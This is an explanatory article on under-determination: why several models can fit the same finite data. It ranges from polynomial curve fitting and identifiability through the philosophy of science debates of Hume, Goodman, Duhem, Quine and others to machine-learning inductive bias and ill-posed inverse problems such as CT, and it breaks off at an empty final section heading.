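# Under-determination in learning from finite observations: why several models can fit the same data equally well

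## Finite data and the many models that fit them

Under-determination occurs when two or more conflicting models are consistent with the evidence. It arises whenever a person or a program has to derive, from a limited number of observations, a rule that also covers cases nobody has observed yet. It affects physicists fitting laws to measurements, economists inferring buyers' behaviour from market prices, and machine learning systems trained on thousands of labelled pictures. Philosophers of science, statisticians, econometricians and computer scientists have all studied the problem, often under different names.

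### A curve through three points

Suppose the observations are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The line y = x passes through all three. So does

y = x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

for every number c, because at x = 1, 2 or 3 one of the brackets is zero and the added term vanishes. Everywhere else the curves part company. At x = 4 the brackets multiply to 6, so the prediction is 4 + 6c, which is 4 if c is 0, 10 if c is 1, and any other number one likes for a suitable c. The disagreement does not begin only beyond the last point, either. At x = 2.5 the line gives 2.5 and the curve with c = 8 gives −0.5.

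A fourth measurement, at x = 4, gives y = 4. This rules out every value of c except 0, and so infinitely many curves. But the family y = x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4) passes through all four points for every c, and predicts 5 + 24c at x = 5. A fifth observation would rule out all but one value of c in that family, but another family with the added factor (x − 5) could still fit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, infinitely many curves still fit the data even after each new point rules out infinitely many others.

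Jeffreys (1948), in *Theory of Probability*, applied the same construction to a real law. A body falling freely is at distance s = a + ut + ½gt² below a fixed level at time t, where a is its starting position, u its starting speed and g the acceleration due to gravity. One can add f(t)(t − t₁)(t − t₂)…(t − tₙ) to this expression, where t₁ to tₙ are the times of the observations and f is any function that stays finite at those times. Replacing the constant c with a function gives still more freedom, because one further observation fixes f at only one further instant, and infinitely many functions share that value but differ elsewhere. So even if every measurement agrees exactly with the law of fall, deductive logic implies nothing about where the body is at any other time. Jeffreys observed that the applied mathematician chooses the simplest law, and thought this reasonable although deduction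 cannot justify it. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited*, a 2008 commentary, criticizes the passage, with some justice, for never making clear what "simplest" means.

Any particular rival in the example is easy to rule out. Two different polynomials of degree d or less can agree at no more than d points, so if the truth is y = x, a single observation anywhere other than x = 1, 2 or 3 refutes the cubic with c = 1. But however many observations are added, other rivals will still fit them all. Whether those rivals matter depends on which models the learner was prepared to consider.

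### The basic terms

A *model* is a candidate rule, function, set or theory that specifies what the observations should be, including those not yet made. The line y = x is one model and the cubic with c = 1 is another. A *model class* is the collection of models that a learner (a person, a statistical procedure or a program) will consider. If the class contains only straight lines, the first two points determine the line, and the third could have ruled that line out. If it contains all polynomials up to degree three, three points leave one number, c, undetermined, and a fourth point fixes it. If it contains polynomials of every degree, no finite number of points is enough to determine the model. The number of observations needed therefore depends on the model class.

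(Usage varies. The economist Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, used "structure" for a single candidate and "model" for the whole set of them.)

*Fit* is the agreement between a model and the observations already made, either exact or within a stated error. *Generalisation* is how well the model does on cases outside those observations. The line and the cubic fit the three points equally well, so we can't tell from their fit which generalises better.

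Generalisation also depends on where the new cases come from. The *training distribution* is the source that supplied the learner's observations. Suppose it supplies random values of x between 1 and 3, the truth is y = x, and the learner has chosen the cubic with c = 0.1. On new cases from the same source, the learner's error never exceeds 0.04, which many people would accept, but at x = 10 the error is 50.4. If the source only repeats the values 1, 2 and 3, a million observations narrow the choice of model no further than the first three did.

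*Inductive bias* is anything other than the data that makes a learner choose one fitting model over another. Jeffreys's preference for the simplest law is an inductive bias. A program that tries polynomials in order of degree and stops at the first that fits has much the same bias, even if its programmer never thought of it as an assumption. Restricting the model class is also a strong bias. A learner with no bias would have no reason to predict 4 at x = 4 rather than 10 or −56.

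### Too few data, the wrong data, shaky data and different notation

The word "under-determined" gets applied to several troubles that have different cures.

*Finite-sample under-determination* is under-determination that more observations of the same kind would remove. A coin that has come up heads in all of its first three tosses may be fair, since a fair coin does that one time in eight, or it may be weighted to land heads nine times in ten. A thousand more tosses would leave little doubt, because a fair coin should give about 500 heads and the weighted one about 900.

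*Non-identifiability* is under-determination that no amount of observation of the same kind would remove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a shopper who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total rules out six oranges, but it allows one orange with eight apples, two with six, and other combinations. A second copy of the receipt would not narrow these down, but a different kind of observation, such as counting the fruit, would. If there are nine pieces, the shopper bought one orange. The textbook example is the line y = (m₁ + m₂)x + b, which appears in *The underlying connections between identifiability, active subspaces, and parameter space dimension reduction* (2018). Enough points will determine the slope to any desired precision, but not m₁ and m₂ individually. If the slope is 3, they may be 1 and 2, or 100 and −97, and every future point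 will fit both pairs equally well.

Koopmans separated these two problems by supposing that the investigator knows the entire probability distribution of the observations, which no finite sample ever gives. Any question that remains open is then a problem of identification. As Manski (2022) summarizes in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, statistical problems shrink as observations accumulate, while identification problems can be reduced only by stronger assumptions or a different kind of data. People do confuse the two in practice. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (2026), a guide for scientists who fit differential equations to data, lists the belief that non-identifiability is a numerical or software fault among the common mistakes. The mistake is understandable, because a program fitting the two-slope line will usually return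 values for m₁ and m₂ with a fit that looks excellent, even though those values may depend only on where its search began.

*Instability* is the case where a unique answer exists but a small error in the data changes it greatly. Mathematicians count this as one of the ways a problem can be ill-posed. Suppose a learner who considers only straight lines has two observations, (1, 1) and (1.01, 1.01). The only line through them is y = x, which predicts 101 at x = 101. If the second reading is off by 0.01, so that the point is (1.01, 1.02), there is still only one line that fits, but its slope is 2 and it predicts 201 at x = 101. Averaging repeated measurements reduces the effect of such errors slowly. If the errors are independent, a hundredfold reduction takes ten thousand readings at each place. Moving the second measurement from x = 1.01 to x = 2 gives the same reduction without extra readings.

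Writers on biological models often use "practical" unidentifiability for problems caused by too little data or by instability, and "structural" unidentifiability for the kind shown by the two-slope line. *Observability and Structural Identifiability of Nonlinear Biological Systems* (2018) explains that more informative data can overcome the practical kind but not the structural kind. New data can help with the structural kind only if they include a quantity that the earlier experiment did not measure.

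Two formulas can be the same function written in different ways, and this is not under-determination. For example, multiplying out x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) gives x³ − 6x² + 12x − 6. The two formulas agree at every value of x, observed or unobserved, so a learner does not need to choose between them.

Whether a model is non-identifiable or just awkwardly written depends on what its symbols stand for. The usual repair for the two-slope line is to write m for m₁ + m₂, after which the data determine both m and b. If m₁ and m₂ were only a clumsy way of writing one slope, this loses nothing. If they are the flow rates of two taps filling the same tank, each tap still has its own rate, and the new notation leaves both rates unknown.

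### What noise does to the set of acceptable models

The measurements so far have mostly been exact, but real measurements contain errors. *Think before you fit* (2025) states the common assumption, for models in systems biology, that each observation equals the model's output plus an error. A model then fits if it matches the data to within that error, so more models fit.

Only one straight line fits the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) exactly. If each y is uncertain by 0.1 either way, every line that stays within 0.1 of the three readings fits, so slopes can range from 0.9 to 1.1 and predictions at x = 10 from 9.2 to 10.8. Uncertainty also lets more of the cubics fit. An exact reading of 4 at x = 4 left only c = 0, but a reading of 4 ± 0.1 allows any c between −1/60 and 1/60, so the prediction at x = 10 can range from 1.6 to 18.4.

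Noise also removes the reason to prefer an exact fit. In *It's all in your head*, a paper on Occam's razor in physics, Fowlie (2026) plots ten measurements of a falling object and a ninth-degree polynomial that passes through all of them. The ordinary law of fall misses most of the points slightly, but if the measurements contain errors, the polynomial has reproduced those errors along with the motion. Jeffreys had already remarked that physicists keep the simple law in such a case.

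The set of acceptable models also no longer has a sharp boundary. When errors can be of any size, even if large ones are rare, every curve could have produced the readings, so the readings strictly rule out none. Manski makes the corresponding point about decisions: sample data ordinarily do not shrink the list of possible states of the world, unless the data could not have occurred under one of those states. In practice, the investigator picks a cut-off or weights the models by how probable each makes the data.

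Most of this extra room is of the finite-sample kind, because independent errors that average to zero cancel out as readings accumulate. But an instrument that always reads too high by the same unknown amount adds that amount to b in y = mx + b. The data then show only the sum of the two, as with the shopper's receipt, and more readings from that instrument cannot separate them.

### Predicting new cases and recovering the structure

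Predicting new cases and finding the structure that produced the observations are different goals, and a learner can achieve one without the other. Someone who knows m₁ + m₂ and b can predict every future y on the two-slope line without knowing m₁. In a series of fair coin tosses, a learner who knows the coin is fair has the structure exactly right but can still predict only about half the tosses correctly.

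Koopmans's main example shows why the difference matters for decisions. In a market where demand and supply both shift about at random, records of price and quantity are enough to forecast the usual spread of prices and quantities, as long as the market goes on as before. But a government considering a new tax on the product needs to know how strongly buyers respond to price. This cannot be determined from the records, because any suitable mixture of the true demand and supply equations fits them equally well. If an analyst presented such a mixture as the demand equation, no one could tell from the records that it was wrong.

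Researchers who simulate planetary orbits know the law that generates the data, so they can check whether a model has learned it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it further on examples of gravitational force and searched for the formula that best described its answers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's; in one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. The same search found Newton's law when applied to a comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities, so the search method probably did not cause the failure.

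A follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the network's design strongly affected this result. The researchers simplified the orbits to one planet around a fixed sun, fed in positions as continuous numbers instead of sorting them into 7,000 bins per coordinate, and varied how many past positions the network could use. With 100 positions, they could read the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse from the network's internal activity almost perfectly (R² about 0.998), and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, they could read the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well. These readings show that a quantity is present inside the network, but not that the network uses it to make predictions. Still, the network that used 100 positions, and whose activity better captured the ellipse, predicted more accurately.

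For a single planet and a fixed sun, continuing an ellipse and computing a force give the same orbit, so both fit the training data equally well. An inductive bias, the limit on memory, determined which one the model learned, and the memory setting that led it to compute a force was not the one that predicted best. Prediction requires only that the models that fit the data nearly agree with the truth on the cases to come, even if they disagree about everything else. Recovering the structure requires that every rival model differ from the truth in something the learner can observe, or that a correct assumption rule out the rivals that do not.

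## The philosophical argument that evidence does not fix theory

### Hume's problem and Goodman's "grue"

Anyone who predicts 4 at x = 4 because the line y = x fits three earlier points assumes that the unobserved case will resemble the observed ones. The Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what could justify this assumption. *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, a section of his 1748 *Enquiry*, uses the example of bread, which has nourished people in the past and which everyone expects to nourish them again. Logic does not guarantee that it will, because there is no contradiction in supposing that the course of nature changes. Experience does not guarantee it either, because arguing that the future will resemble the past because it always has assumes that past experience is a guide to the future, and so is "going in a circle". Hume concluded that people's trust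 in bread does not come from reasoning, though he did not advise them to give it up.

Someone who grants that the future will resemble the past still has to say in what respect. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this in 1955 with an invented word, "grue". According to the definition quoted in Shottenkirk's *Nominalism and Its Aftermath* (2009), the word applies to "all things examined before t just in case they are green", and to everything else just in case it is blue. If t is the start of 2050, a grue thing is either green and examined before 2050, or blue and not examined before 2050, so a thing can be grue without changing colour.

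Every emerald examined so far is green, and because all of them were examined before 2050, they are also grue. The same stones are instances of both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two generalisations predict different colours for the first emerald dug up and examined in 2050.

The definition of "grue" mentions a date, but this does not show that "grue" is more artificial than "green". *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, a set of notes from the University of Notre Dame, gives Goodman's argument. Let "bleen" apply to things examined before t if they are blue, and to other things if they are green. Then a thing is green if it is grue and examined before t, or bleen and not examined before t. Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would therefore have to mention a date to define "green".

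Goodman's own solution was *entrenchment*. When two generalisations conflict, we should prefer the one whose words are better entrenched, meaning that people have used them more in past predictions. People have used "green" in a great many predictions and "grue" in practically none, so "green" is better entrenched. This is a fair description of what people do, but it is a weak reason to expect green emeralds, because every successful prediction made with "green" before t would have succeeded equally well with "grue". Kahane, in *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory*, also judged the theory inadequate.

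In chemistry, the well-entrenched word "inert" led to a false prediction about xenon. Suppose a sample is "inertactive" if it is tested before 23 March 1962 and does not react, or is tested on or after that date and does react. On the evening of 23 March, Neil Bartlett got xenon to react with platinum hexafluoride. The date in the definition was picked with hindsight, and a good rule of induction may sometimes give a false conclusion. Still, all the xenon tested before that day was both inert and inertactive, and chemists, out of habit, used "inert" and wrongly expected xenon to stay unreactive.

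Probability theory makes it plain where the preference for "green" comes from. Let E be the observation that n emeralds examined before 2050 are all green. Then

P(green | E) / P(grue | E) = [P(E | green) / P(E | grue)] × [P(green) / P(grue)],

where "green" and "grue" stand for the two generalisations. Both imply that emeralds examined before 2050 will be green, so the fraction in square brackets that contains E equals 1. A person who starts out a thousand times more confident in green than in grue is exactly a thousand times more confident after ten emeralds, and after ten million. The preference is an inductive bias that was there before the first stone. An emerald examined in 2050 will break this particular tie, but it will not break the tie with a version of "grue" whose date is 2060.

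### What a failed prediction refutes

So far, each piece of evidence has tested one generalisation at a time. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued early in the twentieth century that this never happens in physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two problems that his work combines. Under-determination is *holist* when a prediction fails and the evidence does not show which of the assumptions behind it is wrong. It is *contrastive* when the same body of evidence supports several competing theories.

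Duhem illustrated holist under-determination with Léon Foucault's experiment on the speed of light. Newton and his followers held that light consists of fast particles, and their theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air. The rival theory, that light consists of waves in a medium, implied the reverse. Foucault found that light is slower in water, and the physicist François Arago took this to refute the particle theory. Duhem thought this conclusion rash, because "light consists of particles" does not by itself imply anything about speeds in water. To get the prediction, physicists had to add assumptions about how water and air act on the particles, and those assumptions could be wrong instead.

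Suppose a hypothesis and three auxiliary assumptions together imply a result, and the result does not occur. The four statements can be true or false in sixteen combinations, and the failed prediction rules out only the one in which all four are true. The hypothesis is still true in seven of the remaining fifteen.

Tulodziecki (2025), in *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues*, lists what a stubborn defender of the particle theory of light could have said. Foucault's rotating mirror was not accurate enough, the particles behave differently on entering a denser medium, or some unknown force acts on them there. Duhem agreed that logic permits such changes to the theory, but he thought that physicists also have "good sense", by which they eventually judge further changes unreasonable. His example was Jean-Baptiste Biot, who repeatedly revised the particle theory before giving it up. Duhem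 admitted that good sense is vague and that physicists do not all come to its verdict at the same time.

Two episodes in astronomy show how little help it can be. In the early nineteenth century, Uranus did not move as Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune. Mercury's orbit also departed from the prediction, and in 1859 Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet, a small one inside Mercury's orbit, which he called Vulcan. Several people reported seeing it, but it does not exist. Newton's theory was at fault, and Einstein's general relativity accounts for Mercury's orbit without a new planet. The two proposals looked equally sensible before anyone had searched the sky.

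The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended Duhem's point from physics to all beliefs. In 1951 he described knowledge as a web that touches experience only at its edges. When an observation conflicts with the web, many different changes could resolve the conflict. If a person believes that there are brick houses on Elm Street and sees none, she may give up the belief, or decide that she is on another street, that she is wrong about what brick looks like, or even that she is hallucinating. Quine held that one can keep any statement "come what may" by changing enough of the others, including, in the extreme, the laws of logic. He did not recommend this, and he thought people prefer small changes and simple systems for practical reasons.

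Laudan (1990), in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, objected that "can" is ambiguous in Quine's claim. If Quine meant that people are capable of clinging to a belief against all evidence, he was right, but this is a familiar fact about human folly. If he meant that clinging to it is always reasonable, he needed to show that no rule of scientific reasoning favours one revision over another. According to Laudan, Quine examined only the rule of rejecting theories whose predictions fail. "Reconciling" a theory with awkward evidence is similarly ambiguous. An astronomer could make Newton's theory compatible with Mercury's orbit by declaring that it does not apply to Mercury. That removes the contradiction, but the theory then predicts nothing about Mercury.

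Laudan also separated three claims of very different strength that people put forward under the one name:

- For any finite body of evidence, indefinitely many incompatible theories logically imply it.
- Every theory has at least one rival that the evidence supports equally well.
- The evidence supports every theory as well as it supports any of its rivals.

The curves through three points are enough to prove the claim about logical implication. Laudan complained that writers defend this weak claim when challenged, then draw conclusions that would follow only if the evidence supported all rival theories equally.

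The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a defence available to Quine. The rules of good reasoning that Laudan appeals to are themselves beliefs in the web, so they too are open to revision, and treating them as fixed begs the question. This is a good reason not to regard the rules as beyond dispute. But it does not supply workable revised rules under which belief in Vulcan would be as reasonable today as belief in Neptune. Until someone supplies them, the claim that all rival theories are equally supported is only a conjecture.

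### Rivals that make the same predictions

Duhem used the same experiment to raise the contrastive problem. Even if Foucault had refuted the particle hypothesis itself beyond any doubt, this would not prove that light is a wave in a medium, because light might be some third thing that nobody has imagined. In geometry, refuting one of two contradictory theorems proves the other, but two physical hypotheses seldom exhaust the possibilities. Quantum theory now describes light as neither Newton's particles nor waves in a medium.

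Philosophers usually state the contrastive argument as two premises and a conclusion:

- *Equivalence*: every theory has rivals that contradict it but agree with it about everything observable.
- *Equal support*: any evidence supports theories that agree about everything observable to the same degree.
- *Conclusion*: evidence never justifies believing one theory rather than all its rivals.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave the standard example of equivalence in 1980. Newton believed that the universe is at absolute rest. If the whole universe is instead drifting in one direction at a constant velocity v, every body's position at time t has an extra vt added to it. The distances between bodies stay the same because every position shifts by the same amount, and accelerations stay the same because the drift is steady. Newton's laws relate accelerations to forces, and gravitational force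 depends on distances, so the laws still hold and every observation comes out the same. Each value of v gives a different theory, and these theories contradict one another, but v is non-identifiable because they all predict the same observations.

Van Fraassen held that such rivals do not prevent science from achieving its aim. In his view, *constructive empiricism*, that aim is to find theories that are *empirically adequate*, meaning that everything they imply about observable things is true. Rest and drift are either both empirically adequate or both not, so science can meet this aim without choosing between them. Critics replied that believing a theory to be empirically adequate also goes far beyond the evidence, since it covers all future observations, and that anyone willing to take that risk might as well believe the whole theory. Van Fraassen answered that the risks are unequal. To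 make full use of Newton's theory, a person has to trust its predictions about what will be observed, but does not have to believe that the universe is at rest. The critics are right that his view offers no protection against Goodman's "grue", which is a disagreement about observable emeralds, but he never claimed that it did.

The philosopher P. Kyle Stanford, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry on under-determination, thinks the example hardly generalises. One can drop the claim about absolute velocity and keep the rest of the theory, much as one can write m for m₁ + m₂ when nothing depends on their separate values. Someone who believed the universe was at absolute rest when it was drifting would still be right about almost everything else.

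There are also recipes that produce a rival to any theory. For any theory T, André Kukla proposed as rivals the claim that T's observable consequences are true but T is false, and the claim that the world obeys T only while someone is observing it. Both recipes secure the equivalence premise for every theory, but they also produce a rival to the belief that there is a table in the next room. Stanford therefore sees them as only a version of Descartes's old sceptical worry that a demon might be deceiving us about everything. According to Tulodziecki, the more securely an argument guarantees rivals for every theory, the less it has to do with science in particular.

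Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin attacked both premises in 1991. They argued against equivalence on the grounds that what counts as observable changes as scientists build new instruments, and that theories yield predictions only together with auxiliary assumptions, which also change. Two theories that agree about everything observable today may not do so in fifty years. Absolute velocity is an example. Nineteenth-century physicists thought that light travels through an ether, and if the ether was at absolute rest, measurements on light could reveal the Earth's absolute velocity. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for the Earth's motion through the ether in 1887 and did not find it. Theories that differed only about absolute velocity therefore remained tied, but a different result could have distinguished them.

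Defenders of the argument have two replies. They can compare total *systems of the world* instead of single theories. Such a system already includes all the auxiliary assumptions, so none are left outside it to change. This reply is consistent, but nobody has ever written down a total system of the world, let alone two equivalent ones, so the premise is very hard to check. Defenders can also grant that ties are temporary and reply that the argument only needs a theory to have some equivalent rival at every moment, not always the same one. But a few examples from physics are weak evidence that theories always have such rivals.

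Laudan and Leplin's case against equal support rests on two observations. First, evidence can support a theory that does not imply it. If a broad theory implies both A and B, then evidence for B supports the broad theory, and through it A. Their historical example is Brownian motion, the jittering of small grains in a liquid. Atomic theory did not imply this motion, they say, but the motion supported statistical mechanics, and thereby atomic theory. Second, a theory can imply a result without gaining support from it. The hypothesis that coffee cures colds implies that a cold will clear up after several days of coffee. Colds do, but they also clear up without coffee. Two theories with exactly the same observable consequences could therefore differ in support, for example because only one follows from a successful broader theory.

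Samir Okasha replied in 1997 that this account of support combines principles that cannot all be true. The difficulty goes back to Carl Hempel in 1945. Suppose that evidence for a statement always supports any stronger statement that implies it, and also supports whatever follows from it. The fact that the kettle boiled supports "the kettle boiled", so it supports "the kettle boiled and the Moon is made of cheese", and hence "the Moon is made of cheese". To escape this, Laudan and Leplin have to explain why support passes between the parts of statistical mechanics but not between statements joined by an arbitrary "and". Most scientists would say that statistical mechanics is a unified theory and the kettle-and-Moon sentence is not. That is surely correct, but it adds unity to evidence as a mark of a good theory.

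John Earman replied in 1993 that we cannot judge how serious under-determination is without first specifying a method of inference. He chose the Bayesian method, which updates probabilities as in the formula for the emeralds. When hypotheses concern only observable things, a tie like the one between "green" and "grue" lasts until some observation breaks it. When hypotheses are stated in a richer language than the evidence, two of them may give the same probability to every possible observation, and then no evidence can change the ratio of their probabilities. Under-determination is therefore a greater worry for claims about unobservable things than for predictions of future observations.

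Earman also offered better examples than absolute velocity. One can replace Newton's gravitational force with a curvature of spacetime and get the same orbits. General relativity also permits universes that differ in overall shape, though no observer inside them, even one who lived forever, could collect evidence of the difference. Neither case can be resolved by deleting an unneeded quantity, as the absolute velocity case can. But both come from highly mathematical physics, and according to the encyclopedia, most philosophers of science do not think a few such cases make equivalent rivals likely in fields like geology or medicine. Like Philip Kitcher, they want to see a rival explanation before considering whether it threatens their confidence.

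### Rivals that nobody has thought of

Kitcher's request sounds fair, but Stanford argued in 2001 and 2006 that the history of science gives a reason to worry even when no rival theory is known. His argument requires only *transient* under-determination, Lawrence Sklar's term for cases in which the current evidence supports two theories about equally well but later evidence could separate them, so the theories need not agree about everything observable. If scientists are in this position every time they have to decide whether to believe a theory, it hardly matters that later evidence eventually settles each case.

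Stanford accepts that today's theories are better supported than any competitors scientists have proposed, but he is concerned about the ones they have not proposed. When Aristotle's mechanics was dominant, the evidence of the time also supported the mechanics of Descartes, which nobody had yet thought of. The same was true of Newton's mechanics in Descartes' time, and of modern mechanics in Newton's. Stanford claims that scientists in nearly every field have repeatedly failed to think of radically different theories that their own evidence supported equally well. He infers that they are probably failing to do so now. He calls this inference the *new induction*, and concedes that history can offer only fallible support for it.

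Michael Devitt objected that earlier failures are a poor guide to present ones, because scientists' methods and instruments have improved. Anjan Chakravartty adopted *selective realism*, the view that we should believe only those parts of a theory that tend to survive when a new theory replaces it. Physicists gave up the ether, for instance, but kept Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism. If the parts we believe would survive, a successor theory that no one has thought of yet gives us no reason to doubt them.

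Boge (2025), in *Rethinking Holism and Underdetermination*, argues that selective realism has a hidden problem. If a theory h implies a claim c, then h can never be more probable than c. Suppose a nineteenth-century physicist gives the existence of the ether a probability of 0.3, and no experiment raises it, because a theory without an ether could account for the results equally well. Then any theory that implies an ether has a probability of at most 0.3, however many of its predictions succeed. Boge holds that the parts of a general theory gain support only through the whole, so the selective realist cannot set the ether aside and count the successes in favour of the equations alone. The selective realist can then appeal only to the equations' survival through a change of theory. This is "meta-empirical" evidence, a fact about the history of theories rather than about electricity, and Boge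 regards such evidence as controversial. Yet the new induction is also an argument from the history of theories, so anyone who lets that history lower their confidence in today's physics has no obvious reason not to let it raise their confidence in the parts that last.

### Whether theoretical virtues break ties

When several theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists commonly prefer the one that explains more, unifies more, is simpler, or predicts something new. Philosophers call these properties *theoretical virtues*. Realists, who think that successful theories are probably at least roughly true, regard the virtues as signs of truth. Van Fraassen regards them as reasons to use a theory, not to believe it. Both sides have tended to assume that if the virtues were signs of truth, they would solve the problem of under-determination.

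Tulodziecki disputes that assumption in her book. In real controversies, each theory has some of the virtues, to different degrees, and there is no agreed way to weigh simplicity against explanatory power. (Formal accounts of simplicity try to measure one of the virtues, which would still leave open how to weigh it against the others.) Her main example is the twentieth-century dispute over whether the continents move. Those who thought so could cite the magnetism of old rocks and explain why distant continents have similar fossils, but for a long time they had no plausible mechanism. Their opponents pointed to conflicts with seismology and with the principle that geological processes run at a steady rate. Both views cohered well with some established science and badly with other parts of it. The virtues are also easy to come by, since even "Everything is caused by fairies" is simple and unifies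 a great deal.

A realist could answer that we don't need to weigh virtues against each other when one theory is at least as good as its rival in every respect and better in some. That is true, but Tulodziecki claims that serious rivals are serious because they are seldom related in this way. Her own proposal, the *Epistemic Labour View*, is that science has many goals connected with knowledge besides truth, and that a virtue counts when it helps to achieve one of them in the dispute at hand. This will break some ties and not others, and only historical study can show which. The proposal is a plausible account of how scientists decide what to pursue, but it concedes a good deal to the original argument, because a virtue may help to achieve one of these goals without making the theory any more likely to be true.

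### Whether values fill the gap

Scientists do choose between theories, so if neither evidence nor the virtues settle the choice, something else must. Some philosophers and sociologists have concluded that social and political values settle it. Mary Hesse thought it "only a short step" from Quine's view to social explanations of why scientists accept what they accept. Helen Longino argued that values enter because data alone cannot decide, and that science is more objective when people with different values take part. But under-determination does not show which factor settles the choice. Quine thought it was human psychology, and whether political interests decided a given controversy is a historical question that needs its own evidence.

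Philosophers have recently applied the argument to machine learning, where an algorithm relies on the assumptions in its inductive bias to choose among models that fit the data equally well. Gabbrielle Johnson argued in 2024 that one cannot cleanly separate assumptions that serve knowledge from those that carry social values. One of her examples is a sleeping drug that regulators approved although the trials had ignored differences between the metabolisms of men and women. Many women took too high a dose. Treating the male body as the standard case had seemed to be only a way of keeping things simple. Ravit Dotan reached a similar conclusion in 2021 from the no-free-lunch theorems, according to which no learning method does well in every possible situation. Dotan reasoned that if accuracy cannot select a method without further assumptions, other values are natural candidates for guiding the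 choice.

Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in Machine Learning*, argues that both arguments reach their conclusions too quickly, because the assumptions may be beliefs about the subject matter. A chemist who believes that every crystalline substance has a single characteristic form can examine one sample of a salt and reasonably expect other samples to have the same form. When Yann LeCun and colleagues designed a neural network to read handwritten digits in 1989, they built in the knowledge that a detector useful in one part of an image is likely to be useful in other parts, and they did so for accuracy. Hume would ask what ultimately justifies such beliefs. Perhaps nothing does, but in that case social values don't justify them either, unless they solve the problem of induction.

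Sterkenburg nevertheless agrees that other considerations are unavoidable, and finds them in how engineers build the algorithms. LeCun's group wanted few misreadings, but a plain count of misreadings does not give the training procedure the smooth slopes it needs, so they minimised a squared error instead. They trained the network on postcodes from mail that passed through Buffalo, New York, and somebody had to judge that this handwriting was representative enough. Knowledge of digits does not determine either choice. Sterkenburg leaves open whether such convenience belongs with the ethical and social values that Johnson has in mind. The question matters because few people would call the use of squared error a political commitment.

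Johnson has a separate argument, from what philosophers call *inductive risk*, which Sterkenburg does not try to answer. Any conclusion that goes beyond the data may be wrong, and how sure one should be before acting on it depends on how bad a mistake would be. A program that distinguishes people from other shapes can acceptably make many mistakes if it only switches on office lights, but very few if it steers a car. This argument applies even when no rival theory fits the data equally well and the engineer knows the exact error rate of the only model available.

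## Learning as an inverse problem

Philosophers can seldom list the rivals to a theory, let alone measure how far apart they are, but mathematicians can often do both when the unknown is a set of numbers or a function and they know how it produces the observations. Computing the effect of a known cause is a *forward problem*, and inferring the cause from its effect is an *inverse problem*.

Computed tomography (CT), which images the inside of the body, is a standard example of an inverse problem. The scanner sends X-rays through the patient from many directions. Denser tissue weakens the rays more, and a detector on the far side records the total weakening along each path. The forward problem is to predict each reading from known densities by adding them up along the path. The doctor needs to solve the inverse problem of recovering the densities from the readings alone.

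A simple example is a body of four square cells, with densities a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row. Two horizontal rays measure a + b and c + d, and two vertical rays measure a + c and b + d. If the densities are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the readings are 3, 7, 4 and 6. Mathematicians write this as Af = g, where f is the unknown cause (the densities), g the observations (the readings), and A the *forward map*, the rule that turns causes into observations.

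### Hadamard's three conditions

In 1902 the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard introduced the idea of a *well-posed* problem. In its modern form it has three conditions:

- *Existence*: whatever the data, there is a solution.
- *Uniqueness*: there is only one.
- *Stability*: the solution changes continuously with the data, so a small enough change in the data makes only a small change in the solution.

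A problem that violates any of these conditions is ill-posed. Forward problems in physics tend to be well-posed, but reversing cause and effect generally makes them ill-posed. According to *Inverse Problems in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2009), Hadamard concluded that only problems motivated by physical reality are well-posed, but the reversed problem can be just as physical as the forward one.

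Existence fails in the four-cell body as soon as one detector is wrong. Suppose it reads 6.1 instead of 6. The row readings then add up to 10 and the column readings to 10.1. Both sums should equal the total density, so no four densities can produce these readings. The usual remedy is to accept a *least-squares solution*, one whose predicted readings come as close as possible to the actual ones (Bednarski and Roith, 2025, *Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems*).

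Uniqueness fails even with perfect detectors. Adding 1 to a and d and subtracting 1 from b and c changes the densities to 2, 1, 2 and 5 but leaves all four readings the same. Mathematicians call the set of all such invisible changes the *null space* of the forward map. A diagonal ray measuring a + d would detect this change, because it would read 7 instead of 5. Real bodies are harder to reconstruct because their density varies from point to point. *Analysis and X-ray tomography* (2017) shows that rays from any finite number of directions leave an infinite-dimensional set of objects invisible, even if the scanner records every parallel ray in each direction. No object is invisible to rays from a continuous range of directions.

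Stability is the most troublesome condition. Bednarski and Roith illustrate it with differentiation. Calculating a car's speed from a record of its position is one example. Suppose the record contains an error in the form of a ripple with an amplitude of one millimetre and a frequency of 1,000 cycles per second. The position is wrong by at most one millimetre, but the speed is wrong by up to 6.3 metres per second, because the ripple's maximum slope is 2π × 1,000 × 0.001. At the same amplitude, the speed error increases without limit as the ripple's frequency rises.

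CT has a milder version of the same defect. Schönlieb and Shumaylov (2025) calculate in *Data-driven approaches to inverse problems* that a pattern's strength in the readings is inversely proportional to the square root of its fineness. A pattern a hundred times finer than another is therefore ten times weaker in the readings, and restoring it to full strength also magnifies the detector noise ten times more.

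### The smallest solution and the starting point

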